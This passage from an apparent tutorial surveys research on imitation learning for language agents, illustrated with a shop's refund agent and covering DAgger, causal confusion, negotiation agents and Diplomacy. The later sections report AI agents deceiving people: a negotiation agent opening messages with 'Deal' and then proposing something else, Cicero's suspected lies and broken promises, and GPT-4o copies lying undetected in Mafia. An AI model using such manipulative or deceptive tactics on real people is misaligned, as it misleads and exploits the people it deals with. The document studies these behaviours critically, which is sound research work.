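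The demonstrations were 1,590 successful runs by a stronger model. Context, such as tool results and earlier turns, made up 83% of the tokens, the stronger model's reasoning 11%, and actions less than 6%. Finetuning normally excludes context from the loss, so nearly two-thirds of the remaining tokens would have trained the model to imitate the stronger model's style of reasoning. Sandha and colleagues applied the loss only to the actions and added a penalty if the model's probabilities for the reasoning moved away from their starting values.

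The actions themselves involved a good deal of strategy. In 99% of the runs, the agent's first command was to explore the code, and in 79% it ran a test before submitting its work. A customer service agent uses a similar strategy when it checks the delivery date before promising a refund.

The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. But the result depends heavily on how the training update was added to the model. Sandha and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of adjustments, and merged it into the model's parameters. Parameters are stored with limited precision, so a tiny adjustment can disappear in rounding. The typical adjustment was 1.5% of the gap between neighboring values that can be stored, and merging shrank the update by about two-thirds. So they rounded the parameters at every training step and calculated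 the loss on the rounded model.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Original, as reported by NVIDIA | 60.7 |
| Original, in Sandha and colleagues' own setup | 63.3 |
| Trained on actions, rounded only at the end | 63.5 |
| Trained on actions, rounded at every step | 69.1 |

The gain was 5.8 points, not 8.4, when measured in the same setup. Training on actions with an ordinary merge gained almost nothing. Sandha and colleagues chose which stage of training to release by testing four stages on some of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so 69.1 may be slightly too high. Both trained versions used the same loss, so comparing them can't show how much better it is to train on actions than on full responses.

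Still, the released model behaved as intended. It wrote about as much reasoning per step as the original and submitted fewer wrong answers as finished work. Its scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

Copying only the actions worked badly for Ishmam and Marino, probably because their models could do less beforehand. Their small students solved about 1% of the web tasks without training, so they had to learn how to plan and take notes as well as what to click. Nemotron already reasoned well enough to solve more than 60% of its tasks, and Sandha and colleagues were careful not to change that reasoning. A developer whose agent knows the refund rules but sometimes forgets to call the refund tool could try training on actions alone. If the agent can't work out whether day 41 is too late for a refund, it needs to be trained on the reasoning too.

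### When form does part of the work

These methods are all designed to spend less of the training on form. But form can affect the result, as the donut problem suggested. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* using reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models write before they answer. In a trace, the model tries an approach, checks it, and sometimes starts again.

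Copying such traces can help a great deal. Supervised finetuning on 17,000 of them from DeepSeek-R1 raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 16.7% to 56.7%. To find out which part of the traces mattered, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct ones from another model, damaged them in various ways, and trained the same Qwen model on each version. The table gives the Qwen model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests for each version.

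| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |

Training on traces with wrong answers produced two-thirds of the gain from training on correct ones. The two sets were separate and about the same size, and three AIME questions account for most of the difference in gain. Replacing most of the digits, which can turn a line into "1+1=3", still left more than half the gain, but shuffling the steps removed all of it.

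A model can benefit from copying form even when the content is wrong, as the objection says, but the form that helped here was the order of the steps, with each one responding to the last. Sounding like a careful reasoner, with words such as "wait" and "but", made little difference. Deciding to check a result or give up on a failed approach is a choice about what to do and when, so it is strategy in the sense used for the refund agent, even though it appears as text.

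The model trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted is a good example of copying manner without strategy. It used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but solved fewer problems.

The collapse to 2.7% shows that content mattered too. The model also knew a lot of mathematics before this training, so it could learn when to check its work even from examples with bad arithmetic. Wrong refund limits in Marta's chats would probably do more harm, because the model can learn the shop's rules only from those chats or from its instructions.

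The loss works better for reasoning traces than for Marta's replies because the traces contain much more of the strategy. Checking and backtracking recur throughout a long trace, so a model has to learn them to predict the text well. Marta's 60-token reply contains her decision once, without the reason for it.

Some of the text in a refund chat can still affect which tool the agent chooses. If the agent writes "This arrived 41 days ago, so it's past the limit" before choosing, a refund becomes less likely, while "Sorry to hear that" in the same place should make almost no difference. WebKD's deletion test could distinguish the two sentences, although both might add the same number of nats to the training loss.

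## Why copying moves does not give the agent the strategy behind them

Suppose the developer has given the decisions enough weight, and the agent now correctly predicts 98% of Marta's moves, including her refunds. It can still do much worse than Marta with real customers. The 98% is its accuracy on her chats, where she had made all the earlier moves, and it doesn't measure whether the agent picks its moves for her reasons.

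### One wrong move leads to another

If the agent has a 2% chance of error on each turn, and the errors are independent, it gets through about 67% of 20-turn chats without a mistake (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). A mistake in a conversation also changes the questions that come next, whereas a mistake in a written test with 20 separate questions only loses one mark.

Suppose the agent looks up order 4417 instead of 4471 and apologises to Dana for her broken blender. Dana replies that she has never owned a blender. Marta never mixed up an order number in 5,000 chats, so none of them shows how to correct the mistake, and the 98% figure no longer applies. The agent might keep Marta's friendly tone but still ask Dana what is wrong with the blender.

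In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restate a bound on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

*J*(copy) ≤ *J*(demonstrator) + *T*²*ε*

Here *J* is the expected total loss over a conversation, at most 1 per turn, *T* is the number of turns, and *ε* is the copy's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. *T* is squared because the first error can happen on any of the *T* turns and can spoil all the turns after it. For 20 turns and a 2% error rate, the bound allows 8 spoiled turns, compared with 0.4 if each error spoiled only its own turn. At 40 turns it allows 32. This is the worst case, which some problems reach. If Dana repeats her order number and the agent looks it up again, the error does much less damage.

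### Correcting the agent's own chats

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer first trains the agent on Marta's chats as usual, then lets it handle some chats itself. Marta goes through these and writes down what she would have done at each turn, including the turns after the agent's mistakes. The developer adds her answers to the training data, retrains the agent on all of it, and repeats the process. The bound becomes

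*J*(copy) ≤ *J*(demonstrator) + *uTε* + a constant

where *ε* is now the error rate in situations that the agent itself reaches. The new term *u* is the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if Marta takes over straight afterwards. If she can clear up the blender in one turn, *u* is about 1 and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the chat. If the mistake can't be undone, such as money sent to a stranger, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

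Language agents drift away from their demonstrators. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues studied two coding agents that other researchers had finetuned on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had Claude and both agents attempt the same software problems many times. They then converted the history at each turn into a vector and measured how far the agents' histories were from Claude's. The distance fell until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, while separate batches of Claude's runs stayed close together. The histories include the agents' wording, so some of this distance may be style.

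Lauffer and colleagues then tried a variant of DAgger in which the student starts a run and the teacher takes over at a random turn. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher found and fixed it. The researchers kept only successful runs and trained the student only on the teacher's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a 32-billion-parameter student solved 39.0% after training on equal numbers of these mixed runs and ordinary demonstrations. It solved 34.4% after training on about the same total number of ordinary demonstrations alone. Leaving out the student's moves mattered a lot. With the best mixture of runs, the student solved 40.0%, but when the researchers also trained it on the student's part, it solved 31.8%, hardly more than the 31.2% it had started with.

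*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original DAgger method. Either the student or the teacher was randomly chosen to act on each turn, and the teacher's probability of being chosen shrank as training went on. On every turn, the teacher also supplied the move it would have made. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter student on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems. The last column is the number of problems solved divided by the number submitted.

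| Training | Submitted a solution | Solved the problem | Solved, as a share of submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 11.2% | 21% |
| Copying the teacher's runs | 97.6% | 22.9% | 23% |
| DAgger | 97.9% | 27.3% | 28% |

Copying the teacher's runs taught the student to finish and submit its work, which doubled the number of problems it solved. But its submitted solutions were hardly more likely to be right than before. The untrained model may have submitted mostly on easier problems, in which case the last column understates what the student learned. With DAgger, submitted solutions were right somewhat more often. An 8-billion-parameter student improved similarly, solving 23.4% of problems after copying and 29.8% after DAgger.

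DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and corrects the agent accurately. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that a language agent's mistake may not show until the run is over, and that a teacher model makes mistakes too. If the agent forgets to ask Dana's neighbour for a photo on turn 2, Marta might not notice until the case fails on turn 9.

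### When plain copying is enough

The quadratic bound makes supervised finetuning look worse than it often is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use, and found that under certain conditions

*J*(demonstrator) − *J*(copy) ≤ 8*R* · ln(2|Π|/*δ*) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. In this formula *J* is the expected reward instead of the cost, *R* is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The length of the conversation doesn't appear. If the reward is 1 for a correctly settled request and 0 otherwise, *R* is 1, and the guarantee is the same for 20-turn chats as for 5-turn ones.

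An agent that has made all of Marta's moves so far is still in a situation she would have reached. Only its first departure from her moves matters, and by departing it can lose at most the whole reward. So the copy's success rate can be lower than hers by at most the share of chats in which the two differ at any turn. With a 2% error rate per turn, that is 33 percentage points over 20 turns. Ross and Bagnell take the 2% as given in their bound. Foster and colleagues show that the logarithmic loss controls the chance of any departure in the whole chat, and that this chance falls as demonstrations are added, at a rate that doesn't depend on the chat's length. When they trained copies of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player, the copies' shortfall didn't grow as episodes got longer.

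The theorem requires the model to use the same parameters on every turn, which language models do, and the demonstrator to always make the same move in the same situation. If the demonstrator varies, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every turn also earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the dialogue's length.

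Finally, the model must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. When it can't, the error of next-token prediction can grow in proportion to sequence length, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) suggests that an efficient method is unlikely to do much better in the worst case. This condition is the most likely to fail for a refund agent, because even a very large model can't represent a rule that depends on information it isn't given.

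### What the demonstrator knew

Suppose the shop lets its staff refund late requests from customers whose accounts carry a "trusted" flag, and 70% of late requests come from such customers. The staff can see the flag, but the chat logs don't include it, so the agent's best prediction is "refund" with a probability of 0.7.

If the agent refunds at random in 70% of cases, it agrees with the staff 58% of the time. Both refund in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, and both refuse in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Every reply still reads well, because "I've made an exception for you this time" sounds the same whether or not the customer has the flag. Training on more chats wouldn't help, because the loss on this decision can't fall below 0.61 nats. *RAIL* (2026) shows, for robots and other agents, that some loss always remains when a copy can't tell apart two situations that its teacher treats differently.

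Developers can also create this problem when they use a stronger model to write the demonstrations and show it the correct answer so that its demonstrations are correct. According to *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026), a student model that copies such a teacher directly may learn shortcuts that rely on the answer instead of the steps that lead to it. For example, a teacher given the answer that Dana is due a refund doesn't need to look up her order, and the student could learn to skip the look-up too.

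Missing information can also make the agent misjudge the results of its own moves. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew. So when the model plays, it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every box opened in the records contained one, although the real chance is one half.

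The mistake is to treat the model's own choice as if the expert had made it. If *θ* is the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what happens next, the right conclusions are

- after watching the expert: *P*(*θ* | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) · *P*(*a* | *θ*) · *P*(*o* | *θ*, *a*)
- after acting without knowing *θ*: *P*(*θ* | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) · *P*(*o* | *θ*, *a*)

The notation do(*a*) means the agent set *a* itself. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is, so the first line includes the factor *P*(*a* | *θ*). The second line omits it because the agent's own guess isn't evidence of where the prize is. A model trained only to continue the expert's records applies the first line to every move, including its own.

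In the shop's chats, staff write "I can make an exception for you" only to trusted customers. If the agent happens to write it to someone else, the most likely continuation is the rest of a chat with a trusted customer, perhaps with free return postage. The chat is consistent, even though the agent offered the exception by chance. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the agent can observe enough to work out the hidden fact. The simple fix for the shop is to show the agent the flag that marks trusted customers.

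### More information and worse driving

Extra information can also do harm if it lets the agent predict a move without learning the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings well. On the road, however, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A model trained on the same recordings with the dashboard covered drives well.

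They also report results from other researchers, who trained two copies to drive in the video game GTA V. Only one copy could see where the car had just been.

| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

(Perplexity can't be below 1, so the first row is probably its logarithm.) The copy with more information predicted the demonstrator better but drove worse. A developer who chose between them by loss on held-out demonstrations would have picked the worse driver.

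A car's recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat" for an imitator that has learned only to repeat its previous action. Language agents always see their own earlier turns, so they could learn the same habit. Lauffer and colleagues had to remove training runs in which a coding agent issued the same command three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. Copying the previous action would produce such loops, although they could have other causes.

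In the refund example, the apology plays the role of the brake light. Marta checks the order before she replies, so she knows the outcome when she starts writing. She apologises warmly if the customer will get a refund and more carefully if they will get store credit. The warmth of the apology therefore predicts the decision almost perfectly, and an agent could learn to use it instead of the delivery date. But in its own chats, the agent writes the apology itself and may base its warmth on how upset the customer sounds. An angry customer on day 41 may then get a warm apology and, because of it, a refund.

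Demonstrations alone can't in general show which cue the expert acted on. So de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then searched for which inputs to keep. They searched either by asking the expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Later methods use other evidence. *GABRIL* (2025), for instance, uses recordings of where human demonstrators were looking.

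### Two sellers in one agent

So far all the demonstrations have come from people who behave alike, but real logs include people with different plans. Suppose an agent learns to sell from two good sellers, neither of whom will accept less than €60. Ana opens at €115 and lowers her price by €10 in each of three rounds, so she sells at €85. Ben opens at €85 and refuses to lower his price.

An agent that copied each move separately could open at €85, as Ben does, and then lower its price by €10 twice, as Ana does. It would sell at €65 and gain €5, whereas either seller would have gained €25. Nothing in the transcript would look odd, because good sellers make each of these moves.

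A language model has some protection against this, because it predicts each turn from the whole conversation, including its own earlier turns:

*P*(Ben | moves so far) ∝ *P*(Ben) · *P*(moves so far | Ben)

Ana never opens at €85, so after that opening a model that has learned both patterns well will continue as Ben and hold its price. This is the same inference that failed with the two boxes, where the agent treated its own move as evidence. The inference does no harm here because the agent can choose whose plan to follow, whereas it couldn't choose which box held the prize.

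The protection is only partial. If both sellers open at €100, the opening doesn't show which seller's plan the agent is following, and the agent may copy a move from each before the history makes this clear. The same inference applies to skill. If the agent's first move is one that only careless clerks make, its next move will most likely be careless too.

### Outplaying the players

A model trained to copy many people can also perform better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of roughly 1500.

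They managed this only at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely move almost every time. At the normal setting, a perfectly trained model makes each move as often as the players did, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a copy can never beat the best player it learned from, assuming all the players contribute equally in every position. A low temperature makes the copy work like a majority vote among the players. If three clerks each decide correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

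Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably the ones where a weak player tends to blunder.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer individual mistakes for a vote to remove. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) also gives uncorrelated errors as a condition for gains from this kind of voting. A model that copies specialists can also outperform them by combining their skills, according to the same paper, as long as each specialist mostly gives demonstrations in their own speciality.

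Voting would not help with the hidden flag. At a low temperature, the agent would refund every late request. This would raise its agreement with the staff from 58% to 70%, but it would also refund every late customer who isn't trusted.

### The common move and the winning move

Copying the most common move also fails when most demonstrators make the same mistake. Suppose a customer reports a faulty toaster on day 41. Nine in ten clerks offer store credit, and the tenth asks for a photo, which the shop's rules accept as grounds for a refund. Supervised finetuning teaches the agent to offer store credit 90% of the time, and sampling at a low temperature raises that to nearly 100%. The training loss doesn't depend on outcomes, so it gives no extra weight to asking for the photo.

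Board games show how much playing strength copying can lose, because they have a clear winner and an enormous supply of expert play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied chess, Go, Hanabi and a version of Diplomacy without messages, where copies of experts had turned out weaker than the experts. For example, other researchers trained Maia, a family of chess models, on human games. The weakest Maia models play better than the people they copy, as the majority vote would predict. But the strongest one, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, falls hundreds of rating points short of them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, copies of top professionals had not got beyond the level of a middling expert.

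This pattern suggests that the missing part is planning. A strong player works through what could happen after each move, and the record contains only the move that came out of it. So Jacob and colleagues added a search to the copy. The search looks ahead and estimates each move's value, with a penalty for straying from what people would play. For a policy *π*, the objective is to maximise

*U*(*π*) = *u*(*π*) − *λ* · *D*_KL(*π* ‖ *τ*)

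where *u* is the expected reward and *τ* is the copy, which they call the anchor policy. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)). It is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number *λ* sets how much the difference matters. (They use this form for Diplomacy. In chess and Go, a standard search method does nearly the same thing, with *π* and *τ* swapped in the penalty.)

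If the moves' values are fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to *τ*(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), where *Q*(*a*) is the move's value. In the toaster example, a move's value could be the chance of settling the request correctly.

| Move | Copy | Value | With *λ* = 1 | With *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer store credit | 90% | 0.50 | 86% | 14% |
| Ask for a photo | 10% | 0.90 | 14% | 86% |
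| Have a laboratory examine the toaster | 0.01% | 0.95 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

With a strong penalty, the agent behaves much like the clerks. With a weaker penalty, it mostly asks for a photo, as some clerks do, and still hardly ever sends a toaster to a laboratory, even though doing so has the highest value.

In chess and Go, the search also made the copies better at predicting human moves. The table gives the share of these moves each model predicted with the best search setting.

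| Players | Copy alone | Copy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains are small but well outside the margin of error for all but the weakest chess players. In chess, they grow with the players' strength, as expected if stronger players plan more. With some settings, the models won over 90% of games against the copy alone and still predicted people's moves better than the copy did. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the models against people, so the experiments don't establish that the models reached the experts' level.

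In Diplomacy, a search penalized for straying from a copy of human play could, at one setting, predict human moves as accurately as the copy and score 1.4 times as much against it. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, search held close to a copy also played far better than the copy and predicted human moves about as well or better. An agent can also have a strong strategy without playing the way people do. Without the penalty, the Diplomacy search still scored high but became much worse at predicting human moves, and two Diplomacy agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of them.

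The search in Diplomacy did not need stronger players to learn from, because its value estimates came from a network trained on human games. A refund agent would need a similar estimate of how likely each possible move is to lead to a correctly settled request. A network could learn this from Marta's chats, but only if the shop had also recorded how each request turned out.

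## What negotiation and strategy games show

Unlike the refund chats, bargaining games record outcomes. The rules assign points to every deal, regardless of how anyone sounded. Researchers can therefore train one agent to imitate people and another to earn points, then compare their dialogue and their scores.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known comparison of this kind. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to agree by text chat who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole collection. The values differ between players, so a good deal gives both of them the things they care about most. Each player then enters the split they think they agreed on. Both score 0 if their entries differ or if they give up, which they can do after 10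 turns.

Crowd workers played 5,808 of these dialogues for the researchers. They reached a deal in 80.1% of them and scored 6.0 points on average. Lewis and colleagues then built four agents from neural networks that were tiny by today's standards:

- The imitation agent learned to predict what the workers wrote, as in supervised finetuning.
- The reinforcement learning agent started as the imitation agent and then practised against a fixed copy of it, with its points as the reward. Every fifth update used human dialogues instead, to keep the agent's English from drifting.
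- The planning agent used the imitation agent's network, but considered 10 possible messages on each turn. It simulated five continuations of each, right to the end of the dialogue, and sent the message with the highest expected score.
- The combined agent planned in the same way with the reinforcement learning agent's network.

The imitation agent's perplexity on new human dialogues was 5.47, and the reinforcement learning agent's was 5.86, so the imitation agent was more human-like. Planning changes which message an agent sends but not the network's probabilities, so the researchers also checked how highly, out of 2,083 messages, each agent ranked the one a person had actually sent. The average rank was about 520 for the two agents without planning and about 850 for the two with it. Lewis and colleagues point out that an agent can resemble people less without writing worse English, because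 making different offers also reduces the resemblance.

Each agent then negotiated with people, who had been led to expect a human partner.

| Agent | Points per dialogue, agent vs. person | Dialogues ending in a deal | Points per deal, agent vs. person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 vs. 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 vs. 7.5 |
| Planning | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 vs. 7.4 |
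| Combined | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 vs. 7.1 |

The imitation agent lost to its partners by 1.1 points because it gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues suggest it did so because there are fewer ways to agree than to make a counter-offer. Suppose people accept an offer 40% of the time, always by writing "deal", and otherwise make a counter-offer in one of 20 equally common wordings. "Deal" then has a probability of 40% and each counter-offer only 3%. The researchers ran the agents at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. If each wording starts with a different word, the agent would accept about 90% of the time. Low temperature helped the chess models by removing rare blunders, but here it makes an agent accept too often even if it has learned people's habits perfectly.

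Only the combined agent outscored its partners, by 4.6 to 4.2. But more than four in ten of its dialogues ended without a deal, so it scored no more per dialogue than the imitation agent. It came out ahead mainly because its partners scored much less than the imitation agent's partners, who averaged 5.8. The agent that used planning alone scored the most, at 5.2. The agent trained with reinforcement learning alone scored the least, although it did slightly better than the imitation agent in the deals it closed.

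People broke off talks with the combined agent because it kept rewording the same demand. It also often started a message with "Deal" and then proposed something else. In the workers' dialogues, such a message usually came at the end and the other side rarely kept haggling, so the agent had probably learned that these words get offers accepted. The words worked on the imitation agent, which the combined agent beat by 8.3 to 4.2, with a deal in 94.4% of dialogues. A developer who tested only against the imitation agent would have thought the combined agent by far the best of the four.

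But the combined agent had also learned some good strategy. In one dialogue, two hats were worth 5 points each to it and everything else was worth nothing. It first asked for the hats and all four books, then gave up the books as if making a concession and got both hats. That earned it the full 10 points, and the other player still got 6. Its deals were also more efficient. In 82.4% of them, neither side could have gained without the other losing, compared with 66.2% of the imitation agent's deals.

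### What a failed deal is worth

Which agent is best depends on what happens when talks fail. If an agent closes a share *q* of its dialogues, earns *d* points per deal, and gets *v* points from walking away, its average score is

*S* = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*v*

In this game *v* is 0. With the figures from the table, the combined agent overtakes the imitation agent once walking away is worth about 1 point, and the planning agent once it is worth about 4. These are rough estimates, because people would probably bargain differently if walking away earned them points. The combined agent's stubbornness is acceptable for a seller with a second buyer waiting, but not for a shop handling refunds, because a customer who gives up on the chat still has a faulty product.

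### Choosing the move before the wording

If one network chooses both the offers and the wording, training it to bargain harder can make its English worse. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) separated the two tasks. They collected 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over goods from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Simple rules reduced each message to a move, such as `propose(price=150)`. A network learned to predict the next move from the earlier ones, and a separate component found a sentence in the human dialogues that expressed that move.

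The table shows how the agents did when negotiating with people. Utility is 1 at the agent's target price and 0 halfway between the two sides' targets. When a television listed at $275 sold for $225 to a buyer whose target was $192, the buyer's utility was 0.2 and the seller's was −0.2.

| Agent | Reasonable human behaviour (1 to 5) | Utility | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
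| Imitates words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Imitates moves | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Imitates moves, sets prices by rule | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Reinforcement learning on words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning on moves | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |

Agents trained to imitate moves negotiated better prices than agents trained on the same dialogues to imitate words, though neither was rewarded for the outcome. This fits how the training loss is divided. An agent that learns moves still has to predict when to greet, but not how people word the greeting, so prices and other decisions make up a much larger share of its loss.

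Reinforcement learning on words made the agent's English much worse. Three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote, and it nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" followed by its target price. The version trained on moves still wrote varied, sensible sentences, but it had learned to name a price and refuse to change it. Its practice partner usually gave in after a few turns, but real people got annoyed and left.

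The utility of 1.00 evidently leaves out failed deals, which counted as −1 during training. If they count as −1 here too, the agent's average with people fell from −0.11 before reinforcement learning on moves to −0.56 after, so it did worse on the reward it was trained to maximize. An agent with a handwritten rule to split the difference did better, at −0.08, and people also found it the most human-like. Separating moves from wording protected the trained agent's English, but the agent could still learn a bad strategy from an unrealistic partner.

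In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2018) return to the negotiation over books and hats with a network that learns its own categories of move. The network gives each message one of 50 codes. Training chooses the code that best predicts the reply and the likely deal, and ignores the message's wording, so two messages that propose the same split in different words tend to get the same code. In the finished agent, one part picks a code and another turns it into a sentence. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the part that picks the code.

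They compared this agent with one that writes word by word, in 1,415 dialogues, some of which were between two people. Afterwards, people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Points | Rated language |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word by word, reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Word by word, planning | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| Codes | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Codes, reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 |
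| Codes, planning | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| People | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The agent with codes beat its word-by-word counterpart on both score and language rating in all three pairings, so an agent can bargain better without sounding less natural. Within each design, though, planning and reinforcement learning raised the score and slightly lowered the language rating.

The first and sixth rows are the most useful for anyone who judges agents by reading their chats. People rated the language of these two agents almost the same, at 3.56 and 3.55, but one earned 5.30 points and the other 7.45. Perplexity can miss a difference like this too. A third design, without codes, had a perplexity of 5.21 on human dialogues, compared with 5.24 for the agent with codes. In simulated negotiations with the same opponent, the two scored 5.37 and 6.75. (Yarats and Lewis give no agreement rates for the dialogues with people,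 so the sum for failed deals isn't possible here.)

### Cicero wins without much persuasion

Meta's 2022 agent Cicero has won consistently at the board game Diplomacy without being especially persuasive. Seven players, each in charge of a European power before the First World War, message each other privately to arrange alliances, then all reveal their moves at once. Nobody has to keep a promise. Cicero picks its moves with a search that stays close to human play, much like the one Jacob and colleagues used, and a language model then writes messages to fit the moves. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

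In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied how much of this success came from the messages. They ran 24 games in which people filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Cicero won 20 games, but with that many seats it would have won about 14 by chance, so its win count somewhat overstates its dominance. Comparing results by country is fairer. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), while people finished with 1.0. As Italy, Cicero averaged only slightly more than people, 4.1 to 3.9.

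To measure persuasion, the researchers had players enter their intended moves before each round of messages. If another player then suggested a different move and the player made it, the suggestion counted as a success. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. The software that extracted the suggestions missed some, but it applied the same test to people and Cicero.

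The players knew that some of their opponents were machines, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. This may explain some of Cicero's trouble, since people may be less willing to follow a program's advice. Players also suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But the software detected broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

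Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four couldn't. The three sent ordinary messages, bare statements about moves, or random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The best kind of message added 0.2 more than random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Copies of Cicero are harder to persuade than people are, so messages might matter more in games with people. But Cicero clearly didn't need messages to beat copies of itself, and its wins against people seem to have come mostly from its moves.

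### Lying in Mafia and Among Us

In Mafia and Among Us, a few players secretly work against the rest, who discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. These games ought to reward convincing talk more than Diplomacy does, because the others soon vote out a player who can't pass as innocent.

In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), ten copies of GPT-4o played 35 games of Mafia, with two liars in each. GPT-4 Turbo then read the transcripts, without the players' roles, and guessed who the liars were. It did the same for 28 games played by people. On average, it identified at least one liar in 52% of the transcripts from models and 59% of those from people. Random guessing would have achieved about 38% and 40%.

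Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, but the evidence is thin. With so few games, a gap of 6 or 7 points could easily be luck, and in the games that reached a fourth day, the detector found the model liars more often than the human ones (78% of nine games, against 62.5% of eight). The transcripts also differ greatly in length, with models writing about 110 words per message and people about six. And a GPT-4o liar only had to blend in with eight other copies of GPT-4o, which is easier than blending in with eight different people. The study measures how natural the lying looked but doesn't compare how often the liars won.

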